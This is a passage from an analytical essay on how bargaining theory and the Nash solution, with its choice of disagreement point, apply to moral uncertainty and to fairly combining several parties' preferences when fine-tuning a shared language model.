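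The proviso also does not determine a single reference. In the earlier case, 60 percent of the fine-tuning examples are party 1's examples of A, 20 percent are party 2's examples of C, and the rest are the developer's examples of B. Without party 2's examples, the model would give A 75 percent of the time and party 1 would get 0.925. Without party 1's examples, the model would split evenly between B and C and party 2 would get 0.85. No shared model can give both parties those amounts. But if neither party could have had a model without the other, each party's fallback is the value of having no model. If that value is zero for both, the Nash solution is B. A developer who applies the proviso therefore still has to decide what would have happened without the interaction.

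### Bargaining among moral theories

A single person who is unsure which moral theory is correct faces a similar problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as bargainers. If the person has credence (degree of belief) $p_i$ in theory $i$, the chosen act maximises

$$\prod_i (u_i-d_i)^{p_i}.$$

The main alternative to maximising the Nash product is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which means choosing the act with the highest total value across theories, weighted by credence in each theory. Unlike the Nash product, this method requires a common unit of value across theories.

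Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the bargaining is a metaphor and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They look for a disagreement point that makes the method give satisfactory answers. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but a disagreement point chosen for its results is not independent evidence that those results are fair.

They consider several candidates for the disagreement point. One gives each theory the value of its worst option, either among all the options or only among the Pareto optimal ones. Another is the *random dictator*, described in an earlier section, which picks a theory at random, with probability equal to the person's credence in it, and takes that theory's favourite option. The disagreement point could also be something outside the set of options, such as doing nothing.

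One of their examples shows how much the choice matters. A grant-maker is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The four proposals, with their values under the two theories in that order, are cash transfers (10, 10), vegan leaflets (20, 0), eradicating a disease (15, 9), and painful migraine research on rats (−50, 0). If the grant-maker gives the two theories equal credence and can choose lotteries among the proposals, the Nash solution is as follows.

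| Disagreement point | Its value to each theory | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of all four proposals | (−50, 0) | cash transfers |
| Worst of the Pareto optimal proposals | (10, 0) | disease eradication |
| Random dictator | (15, 5) | 78% disease eradication, 22% leaflets |
| Doing nothing, if worth zero to both | (0, 0) | disease eradication |

Both theories rate the rat research below disease eradication, so it should not affect the decision. But if the disagreement point is the worst of all the proposals, the outcome changes from disease eradication to cash transfers when the research is included. The rival method, which divides each theory's values by their range and sums them, also switches to cash transfers when the research is included. Considering only Pareto optimal options fixes this problem in both methods.

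A developer who used the worst available outcome as the disagreement point would have the same difficulty, because a language model can respond badly in almost unlimited ways. Considering only Pareto optimal policies makes the choice more determinate. In the running example, it gives a disagreement point of (0, 0), which leads to B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an example with the same three payoffs and disagreement point, and find that the compromise wins whenever both credences are between 0.3 and 0.7. The random dictator also leads to B, but they note that it is not well defined when options tied for best under one theory differ in value under others. This would be common for language models, since a party may not care which of many responses it gets.

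Changing the disagreement point can reverse a decision even if every option stays the same. Suppose suffering everywhere matters under one worldview, while only the local neighbourhood matters under another. Measured from the status quo, the two worldviews' gains are (2, 10) from option X and (4, 6) from option Y. The products are 20 and 24, so the Nash rule selects Y. Suppose gains are instead measured from the worst possible outcome, which is 10,000 units below the status quo for the first worldview, because there could be vastly more suffering in the world, but only 2 units below it for the second. The gains become (10,002, 12) and (10,004, 8), the products are about 120,000 and 80,000, and the rule selects X.

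The first worldview loses influence because the difference between X and Y is now a tiny fraction of its total gain. A much smaller number would also reverse the choice: if the second worldview's fallback is 2 units below the status quo, the first worldview's fallback only has to be more than 2 units below it. If lotteries are allowed, the rule goes from choosing Y with probability 3/4 to always choosing X.

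The same mechanism can let a very unlikely theory determine the choice completely, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss as a form of *fanaticism*. Suppose two theories rank two options in opposite orders, each by a margin of 1 unit. The first theory has 99 percent credence and a fallback 100 units below its lower-ranked option. The second has 1 percent credence and a fallback equal to its lower-ranked option. By their formula, the Nash solution is the second theory's preferred option. They still consider the Nash approach somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness, because a huge difference in stakes does not by itself give a theory more weight.

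### Small bargains, coin tosses and a changed verdict

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection to bargaining concerns the size of the decision. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The donation matters much more under total utilitarianism, and the killing matters much more under common-sense morality.

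| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the Nash solution is a coin toss for each, with an expected value of 0 for both theories. If they bargain over both choices together, Jenny lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each theory. Parties that bargain prompt by prompt miss the same kind of gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this dependence on how choices are grouped as a problem, because nobody can plan a whole life as one decision and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer either way, as long as the issues are separable according to both theories.

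They also object that the Nash solution treats dividing a charitable budget between two causes as no better than tossing a coin to decide which cause gets everything, provided the expected values are the same. Most people who want to split their donations would be less happy with the coin toss. This objection has less force for a language model. If the model answers similar requests millions of times, giving A to a third of users and B to the rest does divide the benefits, although each user still gets only one answer.

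Their verdict on bargaining has softened over time. In the 2019 draft and the abstract of the 2023 working paper, they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the article published in 2024, they call it an open question which is better. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, quote the published conclusion that bargaining is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

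### Giving each party a share

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining with a different disagreement point. In their *Moral Marketplace Theory*, each moral theory gets a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it. If the theories fail to agree, the person spends each share as the corresponding theory recommends.

This explains why a donor might split a budget. Suppose Jane has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours deworming and 40 percent in one that favours soup kitchens. According to each theory, the cause it favours is five times as valuable as the other cause. If the theories' units are comparable, Jane maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming. In the marketplace, no trade would be better according to both theories, so Jane splits the money 60-40.

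Trade changes the result if spending on the two theories' causes would otherwise cancel out. Suppose the theories have equal credence, but one favors increasing births and the other favors reducing them. If half the budget goes to each theory's cause, the effects offset each other and both theories get 0. Spending the whole budget on malaria prevention scores 3 on each theory, so the Nash solution selects it.

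Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the objection about small bargains by proposing that a decision should cover every plan the person can decide on now. Jenny can decide about the killing and the money together, so she should. A developer who trains one policy for all prompts can likewise decide on all the policy's responses at once, which favours a single bargain about average rewards. The principle gives less guidance about whether that bargain should also cover next year's model.

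It is less clear what the parties would have shares of in a language model. If each party controls half of the responses, the fallback is the same as the random dictator's and leads to B. If each party instead gets a share of the computing power, the fallback is a separate model for each, which led to about (0.82, 0.42) under earlier assumptions. Credences determine the size of the shares for moral theories, but a developer would have to choose between equal shares and, say, shares based on population. If party 1 has three times as many members as party 2 and controls three quarters of the responses, the Nash outcome is again about (0.82, 0.42).

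### A weighted sum without a starting point

Utilitarians can avoid the question of baselines. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under three modest-looking assumptions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. The assumptions are that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The indifference condition means that society's utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. Since all these utilities are linear in the probabilities, the relationship between them must be linear as well.

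The Nash solution violates these assumptions. In the running example, it ranks a mixture of A and B strictly above either response alone, whereas an expected utility ranking can never place a lottery above both of its possible results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not regard this as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to expected choiceworthiness must violate one of the axioms. A defender of the Nash solution can also argue that a lottery may be fairer than either result because it gives each party a chance.

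Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Since scaling up a party's rewards has the same effect as raising its weight, the weights have no meaning until we fix the units of reward. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, based on an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, but the observer also has to compare different people's utilities. In the running example, B has the highest weighted sum for any weight on party 1 between 0.3 and 0.7. That range is wide, but we still need to fix the units.

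A utilitarian would therefore not use any reference policy as a fairness baseline. A developer could still use one in the KL penalty for technical reasons, but the utilitarian would not count party 1's drop from 0.74 to 0.70 under B as a wrong. Losing something one relied on can be worse than never having had it, and a utilitarian can include that in party 1's reward function. The status quo then matters to the extent that people suffer from the change.

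### What the parties would agree to

Contractualist proposals for AI also appeal to agreement, but to what people *would* accept rather than what they have accepted. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes as its ideal the agreement that rational, fully informed parties would reach. Working out that agreement takes many resources, so the paper proposes that an AI system approximate it, using simple rules for familiar cases and a simulated negotiation for unusual or important ones.

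The researchers tested the idea by prompting models to reason about 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file without permission. Following the usual rule gave the wrong answer in half of the cases, according to the researchers' labels. Models that simulated bargaining were almost always right but used the most text. Models that chose their own method achieved much of that accuracy with less text. The researchers assumed in their labels that the best agreement is the right answer, so the experiment tests whether models can apply the method, not whether the people affected would accept the result.

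The formal version of the proposal measures benefit by the Nash product of each person's gain over a "non-cooperative baseline", which the paper does not specify. Elsewhere the paper defines a contract as making each person better off than their best outside option. These baselines can differ: for a shared language model, the non-cooperative baseline could be the model in service, while the best outside option could be a competitor's product. In the file example the baseline is clear, because the colleague has a right to keep the file private and the default is to leave it alone. The parties sharing a language model have no comparable right that would settle which earlier model the developer should use as the baseline.

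The formula also subtracts a penalty for reasoning from the Nash product. If we record one person's utility in units ten times smaller, the product becomes ten times larger while the penalty stays the same, so the system may needlessly choose a method that requires more reasoning. This way of deciding how much to reason therefore lacks the scale invariance of the Nash solution itself.

Levine and colleagues also suggest that the parties could bargain over how much weight to give each person's welfare, and the AI system could then maximise the weighted sum. This would supply the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. But the negotiated weights would depend on what each party gets if the negotiation fails, so the developer would still have to choose a disagreement point. Levine and colleagues mention equal weights as a reasonable default, which avoids the negotiation but requires measuring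 each person's welfare in comparable units.
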